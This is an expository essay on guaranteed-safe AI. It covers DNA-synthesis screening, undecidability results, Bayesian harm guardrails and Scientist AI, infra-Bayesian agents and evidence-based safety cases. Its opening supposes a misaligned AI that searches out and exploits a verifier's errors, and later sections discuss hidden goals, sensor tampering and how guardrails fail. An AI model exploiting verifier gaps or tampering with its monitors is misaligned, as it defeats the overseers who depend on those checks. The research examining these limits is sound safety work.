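The same worry applies when a capable AI system searches for plans that will pass a verifier. If its aims differ from ours, the model's errors no longer turn up at random, because the search is likely to find and exploit them. The ε in (1 − ε)ⁿ would then be far too low if it were estimated from ordinary use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testing does no better against such an adversary. Even so, the model now has to be right in situations that ordinary use would never reach.

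### Screening DNA

Much of the argument has been about what it would take to prove that a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order, never produces anything harmful. Some of these machines cost only a few thousand dollars and come with no controls on what they make.

On the broadest reading, the proof would have to cover any genetic sequence a customer might order. Somebody would have to define harm and then model everything the sequence could do. The sequence might be the genome of a new virus, or a fragment that someone inserts into human cells with a gene-editing tool. Sceptics conclude that the modeller would have to simulate an entire human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single cell with a pared-down genome, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds calls this a demand for "a thousand years of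 progress in microbiology", and says that about 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown.

Defenders reply that they had something much simpler in mind. A biosafety board would approve safe sequences and sign each one cryptographically, and the machine would refuse to make anything without a valid signature. The statement to prove is then

$$\text{for every sequence } s:\quad \text{the machine makes } s \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the board signed } s.$$

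This is a claim about software and hardware, with no biology in it.

Both sides can find support in the original papers. Tegmark and Omohundro make a narrow claim when they give the example of a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But they also imagine design software that produces only molecules provably safe for humans, and Dalrymple and colleagues write of keeping the risk of harmful applications of a sequence below a conservative bound. These last two are claims about biology, and the sceptics' reading of them is fair.

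The signature check looks feasible and worth having. The proof doesn't have to cover biology because the board judges that, so the machine is only as safe as the board's judgement. Safety also depends on the signing key staying secret and on nobody joining approved fragments into something the board would have refused. The physical machine must also match the design in the proof, and sceptics note that no customer can compare every transistor with that design. Defenders would add hardware that detects tampering and erases its own keys, which helps, but someone would then have to verify the tamper detector.

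Some defenders also sketch a check that includes a little biology. To infect a person, a virus has to get into a human cell. The verifier would therefore model every pairing of a protein that the virus encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells, each in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could let the virus in, the machine would be allowed to make it. It would refuse anything doubtful, including some useful gene therapies.

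This is the cautious modelling that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, and it replaces an impossible simulation with a possible but enormous one. It is sound for viral infection if viruses can infect only through contact between such proteins. It does not cover DNA that does harm by another route, such as a toxin gene that somebody puts into a gut bacterium. A modeller can add toxins to the list, but only biologists can judge whether the list is then complete, and they may be wrong.

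### People in the model

Unlike the physical harm a virus does, many of the harms that people fear from AI depend on how someone's mind responds, and these are hard even to define. A specification that forbids false content would not rule out a genuine photograph that misleads because it appears out of context. The developer of a chatbot also cannot know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, and so cannot know whose response to model.

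Critics have asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, since it would have to include every way a person might respond to a message. The pedestrian at the kerb was manageable because only his position mattered, and the model assumed he would enter at most one lane. Nobody knows a comparable limit on what a message can lead its reader to do. A model in which any message may lead to any action is sound, but under that model only a system that sends no messages is safe.

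The best answer so far is to restrict what an AI system can say, which avoids the need to model the reader. Suppose that the system may answer only questions with exactly one correct solution, and must prove both that its solution is correct and that no other exists. It can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information per question, which leaves almost no room for manipulation, however skilled it is. Such a system cannot write a letter, give advice or hold a conversation, and critics reasonably ask what share of useful work it could still do. Some supporters accept this limit. They consider natural language too open a domain for their method and would apply it to electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is better.

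AI systems might also help to write the missing models. Sceptics argued in 2024 that even an expert-level AI system would only add more experts to fields where human experts have already spent millions of hours. That now looks too pessimistic about finding proofs, given the results on verified programs that ARIA cites. But people or machines still have to do experiments to learn what an unknown RNA does, however quickly AI systems can find proofs.

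### Rice's theorem

The mathematical argument starts from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Safety is normally a property of this type.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose that "safe" means never issuing the command RELEASE, and that we had a perfect safety checker. For any program M and input w, we could write a new program that runs M on w, discards M's output, and then issues RELEASE. This new program is unsafe exactly when M finishes on w. The checker would therefore solve the halting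 problem, so it cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs. But suppose a filter replaces every RELEASE in the output of a program M with HOLD. A one-line proof shows that the combined program never issues RELEASE, and it holds for any M, so nobody needs to find out whether M would have issued the command. A gatekeeper works in much the same way. Supporters argue more generally that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their own so that a proof is possible.

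Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but it allows one that sometimes replies "don't know", never approves an unsafe program, and rejects some safe ones. For safety, rejecting a safe program is a better error than approving an unsafe one, although a checker that rejects too many programs will be of little use.

### Gumbau Mezquita on changing systems

Gumbau Mezquita's preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify that a fully general system will stay safe. This is the most sweeping recent claim built on Rice's theorem.

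For systems that do not change, he responds to a proposal he attributes to Melo and colleagues (2025) to build AI only from machines that always halt and have a finite domain, because an exhaustive check of such a machine must eventually finish. He agrees that this works in principle for any one fixed machine, but objects that the check may take impossibly long. Chess, for example, has around 10⁴⁴ positions, and a computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years. He also objects that a guarantee for all finite hardware configurations at once runs into Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement of first-order logic holds in every finite structure.

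The point about time is serious, and it applies even to chess, where the environment is closed. The appeal to Trakhtenbrot is weaker. A manufacturer needs a proof only for the machines it sells, not for every possible machine. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out a method that works for all statements, but a particular statement may still be provable. For example, computer scientists can prove by induction that a sorting program works on lists of every length, which is a claim about infinitely many finite cases.

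Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that rewrite themselves using a rule Φ, which turns each program into its successor. He proves that if Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it keeps its status, safe or unsafe, under Φ. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of keeping that status rather than to safety itself.

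He concludes that even when a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can tell whether its successor will be. His own example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one for input 0. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so if we know a program is safe now, we also know its successor will not be. The only undecidable question is whether the program was safe to begin with.

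His conclusion does hold for some other update rules. Suppose that the successor is safe only if the current program finishes a certain calculation that has no bearing on its safety today. Predicting the successor's safety then means solving the halting problem. So no method works for every self-modifying system, but one might work for many of them. For example, a program can rewrite itself forever behind a filter that it cannot alter and never issue RELEASE. He himself concedes that his theorem may not apply if designers permit only a small fixed set of changes, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

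Another of his theorems concerns verifiers that look at a finite sample of a system's behaviour and approve whenever the sample is correct. For any such verifier, he constructs a sequence of systems that behave well on each sample and badly elsewhere, so they pass every check. This is an argument against testing, and supporters of proof make a similar one. He wrongly extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, but a proof works from the program's code and can cover infinitely many inputs without running any of them. The same mistake weakens his argument that only a general AI could supervise another, so that each supervisor would need its own supervisor, because a small proof checker can check the work of a far more capable system.

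### Panigrahy and Sharan on trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time, as they define these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI only if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

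In its simplest form, the proof takes a system A that always gives some answer and builds a program G around it. G runs A on the question of whether G always stops. If A outputs yes, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. The answer yes would therefore be false, so a safe A never gives it, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A to be safe can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, so A fails on a problem that a human can solve.

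Weakening the definition of safety does not remove the problem. Even if A only has to state probabilities within 0.25 of the truth, it must still abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

The theorem doesn't show that A is dangerous. Given G, A fails to give the right answer but makes no false claim, so it is still safe by the paper's definition and only falls short of a strict standard of generality. A person would also be stuck if asked to predict a program that does the opposite of whatever they predict. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their definitions are strict and their examples are worst cases, and that a system with this limit could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their definition of safety also leaves out most of what matters on a road, since a car can hit someone without making a false claim.

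### The program and its surroundings

All of these theorems are about programs, and they would hold even for a computer that had no contact with the outside world. The controller in the braking example needs only a few lines of arithmetic, which an engineer can verify completely, but the car still hits the obstacle on ice. Verifying arbitrary programs and accounting for road conditions are therefore separate problems, and solving either one would leave the other unsolved.

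The internet shows the same difference in a setting made almost entirely of software. A programmer can prove that a program meets its specification for every message it might receive, whoever sends it. To prove that the program never damages anything else, she would have to show that no sequence of harmless-looking requests from it will ever trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on another continent. Her model would have to include the code of that server and of everything else the program might reach. The main obstacle is that she has no list of those systems. Incomplete physics and poor measurement matter less here because software follows exact rules.

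The mathematical results therefore leave open the same main question as the empirical objections, which is whether the world behaves as the model allows. An engineer can sometimes derive that premise from a wider model, as when physics justifies a figure for braking performance, but the wider model then needs its own justification. At some point, the claim that a model includes everything relevant has to rest on evidence from the world, such as observations of whether a road ever freezes, and no proof inside the model can supply that evidence.

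## The case for bounding the probability of harm under uncertainty

An AI system can keep many rival theories of the world and weigh them by how well they explain what it has observed. It then refuses an action if any theory that is still plausible gives a high probability of harm. The designer must know that the true theory is among those considered, but does not need to know which one it is.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop this idea as a possible verifier for Guaranteed Safe AI. Suppose several theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. The average of their estimates of the probability of harm can be low even when the correct theory predicts disaster, whereas the highest estimate is never lower than the correct theory's. Real theories are not all equally credible, so the proposed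 system weighs them and ignores those with too little weight. It repeats the calculation for each action as it comes up, because nobody can check every possible situation in advance.

### Prior, posterior and plausible set

A theory τ assigns a probability to every possible set of observations, and a probability of harm to each action in each context. Its prior P(τ) is the weight it has before any data arrive. Its posterior P(τ | D) is its weight after the data D, which Bayes' rule gives as

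$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)},$$

where P_τ(D) is the probability that τ gave to the data. If one theory made the observations ten times as probable as its rival did, its odds against that rival rise tenfold.

The plausible set is chosen from theories ranked by posterior weight, from highest to lowest. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. The cautious bound is the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives, and a guardrail rejects the action if this bound exceeds a set limit.

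Suppose that the car from the braking example wants to drive at 20 m/s with a 54 m gap on a cold morning. Its observations leave it with three theories:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Damp road | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Ice | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The average probability of harm is

$$0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.09 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.0117,$$

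or about 1.2%, and ice contributes three quarters of it. The cautious bound depends on α:

| α | Plausible theories | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01 | Dry, damp, ice | 90% |
| Above 0.01, up to about 0.091 | Dry, damp | 2% |
| Above about 0.091 | Dry | 0.1% |

With a 5% limit, the car must slow down if α is 0.01 but may carry on if α is 0.02. Carrying on has a 90% chance of causing harm if the road is icy, but slowing down is unnecessary on about 99 out of 100 such mornings. If α is small enough, the car might hardly ever move, because there is nearly always some theory under which it crashes.

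The car would also carry on if it used the average. If the weights are reliable, 1.2% is the best single estimate of the risk, so the case for the cautious bound depends on doubting the weights.

### What the theorems guarantee

Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for independent, identically distributed data and another for data of any kind. The bound for independent data has these assumptions:

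- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The theories form a countable list, which may be infinite, and no two of them are the same distribution.
- The true theory τ* is on the list, with a prior above zero.

The true theory's posterior weight then tends to 1 with probability one. From some number of observations onwards,

$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*) \le P(H \mid x, \tilde\tau),$$

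where H is harm, x is the action and its context, and τ̃ is the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. The proof relies on the fact that with enough data the true theory outweighs every rival. If a rival with less weight still has the larger product, it must give a higher probability of harm than the true theory does. If no rival has a larger product, τ̃ gives the same probability of harm as the truth. In the car example the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.009, so τ̃ is ice and the bound is 90%.

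The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. Suppose a car's tyres slip on one stop in 100, while the rate is one in 50 under a rival theory. It typically takes about 1,500 stops to raise the odds in favour of the true rate a hundredfold. If the rates are one in 100,000 and one in 50,000, it takes about 1.5 million stops.

Driving data are not independent, partly because the car's own choices affect what it sees next. The more general theorem therefore drops the assumption of independence, and also allows theories that coincide. Each theory now assigns probabilities to whole histories, so it can describe a summer followed by a winter. The list must still be countable and contain the true theory with a prior P(τ*) above zero. The designer also chooses an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails, and sets

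$$\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*).$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious bound is then at or above the true probability of harm at every moment, for every action and context.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight, which never rises on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share whose price never rises in expectation. The chance that the price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20, because otherwise buying the share and selling at that price would make money on average. So with probability at least 95%, the true theory's weight never falls below a twentieth of its prior. If α is below that level, the true theory then stays in the plausible set, and the maximum probability of harm over that set is at least the true theory's.

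The result is strong because it covers changing conditions and contexts the system has never encountered. It also retains theories that fit the data equally well so far. Bengio and colleagues give the example of one theory about when harm occurs and another about when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, this remains true of both theories, and the odds between them stay the same as in the prior. With a small enough α, both are very likely to remain plausible, so a system could refuse to tamper with the sensor even if it has never seen anyone do so.

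However, because of the condition on α, demanding more confidence can make the bound much looser on the same evidence. Suppose each theory about the road began with a prior of one third. For 95% confidence, α can be just under 0.0167, which excludes the ice theory and gives a bound of 2%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, which includes the ice theory and gives a bound of 90%.

### The exploding bandit

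Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated "bandit", a slot machine with several arms that pay random rewards. It has ten arms, each with a known list of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. The agent considers all 1,024 possible hidden lists as theories and gives them equal priors. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and ends early if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of the best arm, which makes the machine explode. The agent favours arms that it expects to pay well, which are also the dangerous ones.

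The researchers compared guardrails based on each theorem with one that uses the posterior average and a "cheating" guardrail that uses the true theory. They ran 10,000 episodes and tried several limits on the probability of harm per pull. With a limit of 10%, even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions. This is expected because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

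The performance of the guardrail based on the general theorem depended heavily on α. It rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward, and it rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, so explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The guardrail based on the theorem for independent data, whose assumptions the bandit violates, was about as conservative as the first guardrail with a small α.

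Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing if α is above about 0.001. The intermediate values of α that allowed a useful amount of reward were almost certainly above 0.001, so the guardrail seems to have been useful in this experiment only at settings where the theorem did not apply. When α was large, the bound was usually too low for arms with a true 50% chance of explosion.

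Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe actions might reduce it. The experiment also could not test what happens when the true theory is missing, because the hidden list was always one of the 1,024.

### When the true theory is missing

Assuming that the list of theories contains the true one is the probabilistic counterpart of assuming that a model is sound, and it is just as hard to justify in an open environment. If the list omits the true theory and the data are independent, the learner's posterior concentrates on the false theories whose predictions of the data are closest to the truth, and these may badly understate the harm.

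Suppose a system considers only two theories of how often a car slides when it brakes: one stop in ten, or one in a million. The true rate is one in 200, and over 1,000 stops the car slides five times. Those five slides count heavily against the one-in-a-million theory, but the 995 normal stops count even more heavily against the one-in-ten theory. The odds end up at about 3 × 10²⁰ to one in favour of the one-in-a-million theory, which understates the risk 5,000-fold. With any practical α, only that theory is plausible, so the cautious bound is also one in a million. More data of this kind only make the system more confident in it. An engineer who saw five slides would probably reject both theories, but Bayes' rule only compares theories with one another, so it can strongly favour one even when they all fit the data badly.

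The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin and a learner that considers only two equal and opposite biases, say 60% heads and 40% heads. After 10,000 tosses, 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails would be an ordinary result, yet it gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one in favor of 60% heads. Eventually tails will take the lead and the learner will become just as sure of 40% heads, and it will keep switching between the two theories forever.

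Even a tiny prior on the correct rate of one in 200 would have been enough to correct the car's estimate. If the system had given that rate a prior of one in a billion, the same 1,000 stops would have made it about 20 million times as probable as the one-in-a-million theory. This is a good reason to make the list of theories as long as possible.

### A prior over all programs

The most ambitious list of theories contains every computer program that makes predictions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. The list then includes the true theory as long as some program describes the world, including its random events. That assumption is far weaker than assuming an engineer thought of the right theory.

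Doing the computation exactly is hopeless. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, the length of a dozen characters of text, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. Some programs also never finish, and Turing's result means that no algorithm can identify all of them.

A broad prior also makes the cautious bound much less useful. If the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and 95% confidence requires an α below about 4 × 10⁻³². Suppose we add an instruction to the true program saying that the next action causes a catastrophe. If this adds 30 bits, the new program has about a billionth of the true program's weight, and no past observation counts against it. It is easily plausible at that α, and a similar program exists for any action, so the guardrail would reject everything. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that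 simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a practical approximation called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing any goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, another would answer questions using those theories, and both would represent their uncertainty explicitly. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer with more computing power, because it would get closer to the single correct solution to its training objective.

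LawZero, a Montréal non-profit whose scientific director is Bengio, followed with the formal case in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network, the Predictor, that learns to approximate the posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X", so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer.

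Their main theorem concerns hidden goals:

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained, randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C_bad limits how much training can raise that share. They argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false reassurances. If a chatbot's guardrail had to make 100 wrong judgements for each of 100 users to cause serious harm, and each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say this figure is only illustrative, that the theorem does not assume independence, and that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly. Experiments could show that R_shell is too large, but could not on their own certify that it is small.

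The theorem does little to settle whether safety can be guaranteed in open environments. Bengio and colleagues still require that at least one model on the list is correct, and defend this by allowing programs of any length. They also assume that the mechanisms behind future events are the same as those behind past ones. The exact posterior is intractable, and they leave quantifying the possible error in the network's approximation to future work. Whether a trained network's uncertainty estimates are accurate is a separate, empirical question. The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data, or establish that the data contain enough for even a perfect posterior to recognise a hazard, so a car whose data contained no sign of ice could meet every condition of the theorem and still crash.

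The guardrail's rule has also changed. The guardrail now withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor, and it takes these odds from the Predictor's overall estimate. That estimate approximates the posterior average, which is 1.2% in the car example, whereas the cautious bound can be 90%. The new rule avoids much of the overcaution but loses the old rule's protection when a theory that predicts disaster seems improbable but is true. A strict threshold restores only part of that protection. Many answers that each pass the threshold may together create a large risk, so the designer has to check the whole deployment separately.

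LawZero acknowledges most of these limits. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or larger systems that act on the Predictor's answers. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

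### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Another response to misspecification is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Under imprecise probability, an agent facing Knightian uncertainty considers a set of distributions and chooses the action whose worst-case expected result is best. The agent doesn't need to assign weights to the distributions, but the set must still contain the true one.

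*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. One arm of a bandit pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Unknown causes, possibly an adversary, can change both probabilities within these ranges at every step. The cautious agent always pulls the second arm, which pays out with probability at least 0.4, even if the first has paid better so far, because an adversary could be luring it into switching.

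Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, combines such sets with learning. An agent can hold many hypotheses, each of which is a set that may leave much of the world undescribed. For example, one hypothesis might specify that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² on a dry road, but nothing about pedestrians. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which ARIA helped to fund, includes hypotheses that constrain only the result of one recommended action in each situation and allow anything to follow from the others. The list of hypotheses can therefore be adequate without including a complete true theory, as long as the real world fits one of these partial descriptions.

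The agent scores a plan by its worst case over a set of evaluators:

$$\underline{E}[f] = \min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)} \left(\lambda\,E_\mu[f] + b\right).$$

Here f is the reward for each possible history, μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. Ordinary Bayesian updating discards the histories that an observation rules out. An infra-Bayesian agent instead adds to b the value those histories would have contributed. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it judged best at the start. If it only recalculated the worst case after each observation, its choices might depart from that plan.

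Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives a learning algorithm for such hypotheses and proves bounds on its regret, the total shortfall against the best policy. These bounds limit the total over many rounds, so they do not by themselves rule out a fatal loss in any single round.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the better arm can also lose 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent whose prior put the share at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability to a world being risky, had a rate of 4%, the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median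 regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. It had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian agent had a rate of 1.5%. The implementation so far handles only small lists of hypotheses and problems with a finite number of outcomes.

The experiment shows that the agent was protected against badly wrong weights, but both kinds of world were among its hypotheses. It would be protected from a trap that nobody had described only if at least one hypothesis allowed for disaster on that arm. If a hypothesis allows for disaster on every arm, the arms' worst cases are equally bad, and the agent has no reason to prefer one arm to another.

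## The case for safety arguments built on evidence instead of proof

Every guarantee discussed so far depends on a sufficiently complete list of behaviours, theories or partial descriptions of the world. Safety engineers expect such a list to have gaps. For a whole system in an open setting, they make a safety case, an argument from evidence, and revise it as more evidence comes in. That evidence can include proofs, alongside track tests, simulations and records from the road.

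Rueß and Burton (2022) explain in *Safe AI* why older safety standards do not fit systems that learn. Those standards assume that a person can take over when something goes wrong, that the machine behaves predictably enough to test, and that engineers can completely specify correct behaviour in advance. An automatic emergency brake can break all three assumptions. It has to act faster than a human can, it may use a neural network whose mistakes are hard to predict to perceive the road, and it encounters situations that nobody specified. A safety case requires the manufacturer to argue that the product itself is safe, whereas following an older standard mostly shows that the manufacturer carried out the prescribed steps.

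### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives a strict method for building such an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. For a robotaxi, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on the streets of Phoenix without a driver. A narrower claim might be that it never hits a stationary obstacle ahead. The braking proof supports that narrower claim only if the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² wherever the car drives, which is a separate claim that needs evidence from track tests and weather records.

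Bloomfield and Rushby want every step up the tree to be deductive, so that the narrower claims together imply the one above. Suppose engineers argue that a car is safe because they have dealt with hazards 1 to 40. The conclusion follows only if there are no other hazards, so they have to add that as a claim and find evidence for it. On an open road, they can never find complete evidence. While evidence is missing, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a placeholder claim so that the gap is visible to everyone. The safety case therefore needs the same premise as a formal guarantee, but the engineers have to argue for it and keep checking it.

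Evidence also has to tell a true claim from a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false:

$$\frac{P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \text{not } c)}{P(e \mid c) + P(e \mid \text{not } c)}.$$

Suppose a car passes a braking test on a dry track with probability 0.99 if its brakes are good enough for winter, and 0.95 if they are not. The measure is then 0.04/1.94, or about 0.02, so a pass is almost no evidence that the brakes are good enough for winter. On an icy track, where the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.05, the measure is 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to ask whether they would have seen the same result if the claim were false, usually without putting in actual numbers.

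A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, for instance because all the brake tests took place in July. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a car that braked at only 4 m/s² one morning in January. The engineers can show that the defeater is mistaken, or change the car or the case to deal with it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that they may otherwise have to accept it as a residual doubt if the system is to go into use. The method sets no threshold for how strong the evidence must be, so whoever applies it has to decide.

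Bloomfield and Rushby call a safety case indefeasible when its authors have attended to every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Residual doubts are allowed if somebody has examined them and made a conscious decision about them. But they write that a case stops being indefeasible when there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Taken literally, this rules out every safety case for an open road. In practice, the criterion can only mean that a thorough search for doubts, or "defeaters", found no more, and thoroughness is hard to judge. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) sorts known defeaters into seven broad categories because engineers have had no structured way to look for them.

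It is also hard to say how confident a whole case should make anyone. If the argument is deductive and rests on 20 independent claims, each with 95% confidence, the confidence in all of them together is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and got implausible results from each by slightly altering its inventors' own examples. A single percentage for a whole safety case therefore deserves little trust. Numbers for individual pieces of evidence are easier to check.

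### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with cars that do harm although nothing in them has broken. A camera may work exactly as its maker intended and still fail to pick out a pedestrian in fog. The standard sorts driving scenarios in two ways, by whether the engineers know about them and by whether the car handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
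|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car stops behind a parked van on a dry road | The car cannot tell ice from wet tarmac |
| **Unknown** | Nobody considered a carnival float, but the car would stop for one | Nobody considered a combination of light and traffic that hides a lorry from the car |

Rueß and Burton describe the aim as enlarging the set of scenarios known to be safe. Engineers reduce the known unsafe scenarios by improving the car or keeping it off certain roads, and they search for unknown unsafe ones with as much effort as is practical. One such unknown scenario led to a fatal crash of a car in an automated driving mode. It was a rare combination of a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Once investigators had described it, engineers could reproduce it and work on it as a known unsafe scenario.

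Rueß and Burton point out that carmakers collect driving scenarios on a large scale, hoping to turn the open road into something like a "digital rail", but that it is unclear how they would know when they had enough. The standard's categories don't show how many scenarios are still in the bottom right-hand corner.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for autonomous products. It centres on a safety case, which the developer has to write and submit to independent assessment. Its long lists of hazards and common mistakes prompt the developer to address each relevant item or justify leaving it out. The standard does not prescribe a technology, a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate.

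It also requires the developer to define safety performance indicators, measurements that show during operation whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, if the case claims that the car detects pedestrians at 50 m, the fleet can record how often its cars first detect one at 20 m. Frequent late detections are a defeater even if nobody has been hurt. Zou similarly requires the car itself to notice when visibility or road conditions go beyond what its safety case assumed and to work out what that means for safe driving.

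### What a record without failures shows

Much of the evidence in a safety case consists of long periods in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that each of n independent trials fails with the same probability p. The probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p at 95% confidence, we look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

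For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, an upper limit of about three failures in a thousand. The 95% means that if the true rate were any higher, a thousand trials would all succeed less than one time in 20. The calculation assumes independent trials under constant conditions, so a thousand successful stops on dry roads can't be used to limit the failure rate on ice.

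Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. That would only show that the fleet was no worse than people. Each fatality along the way lengthens the test, and a major software update raises the question of whether the earlier miles still count.

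Aircraft have much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand. They also rejected the shortcut of having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, multiplying their modest failure rates would give a tiny one. But separately written programs can fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they almost never do would take as much testing as the original claim.

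In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from the other direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a clean record should lead somebody to expect next. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, represented by equal weight on every possible rate, the chance of surviving a further time s after a time t without failure is

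$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

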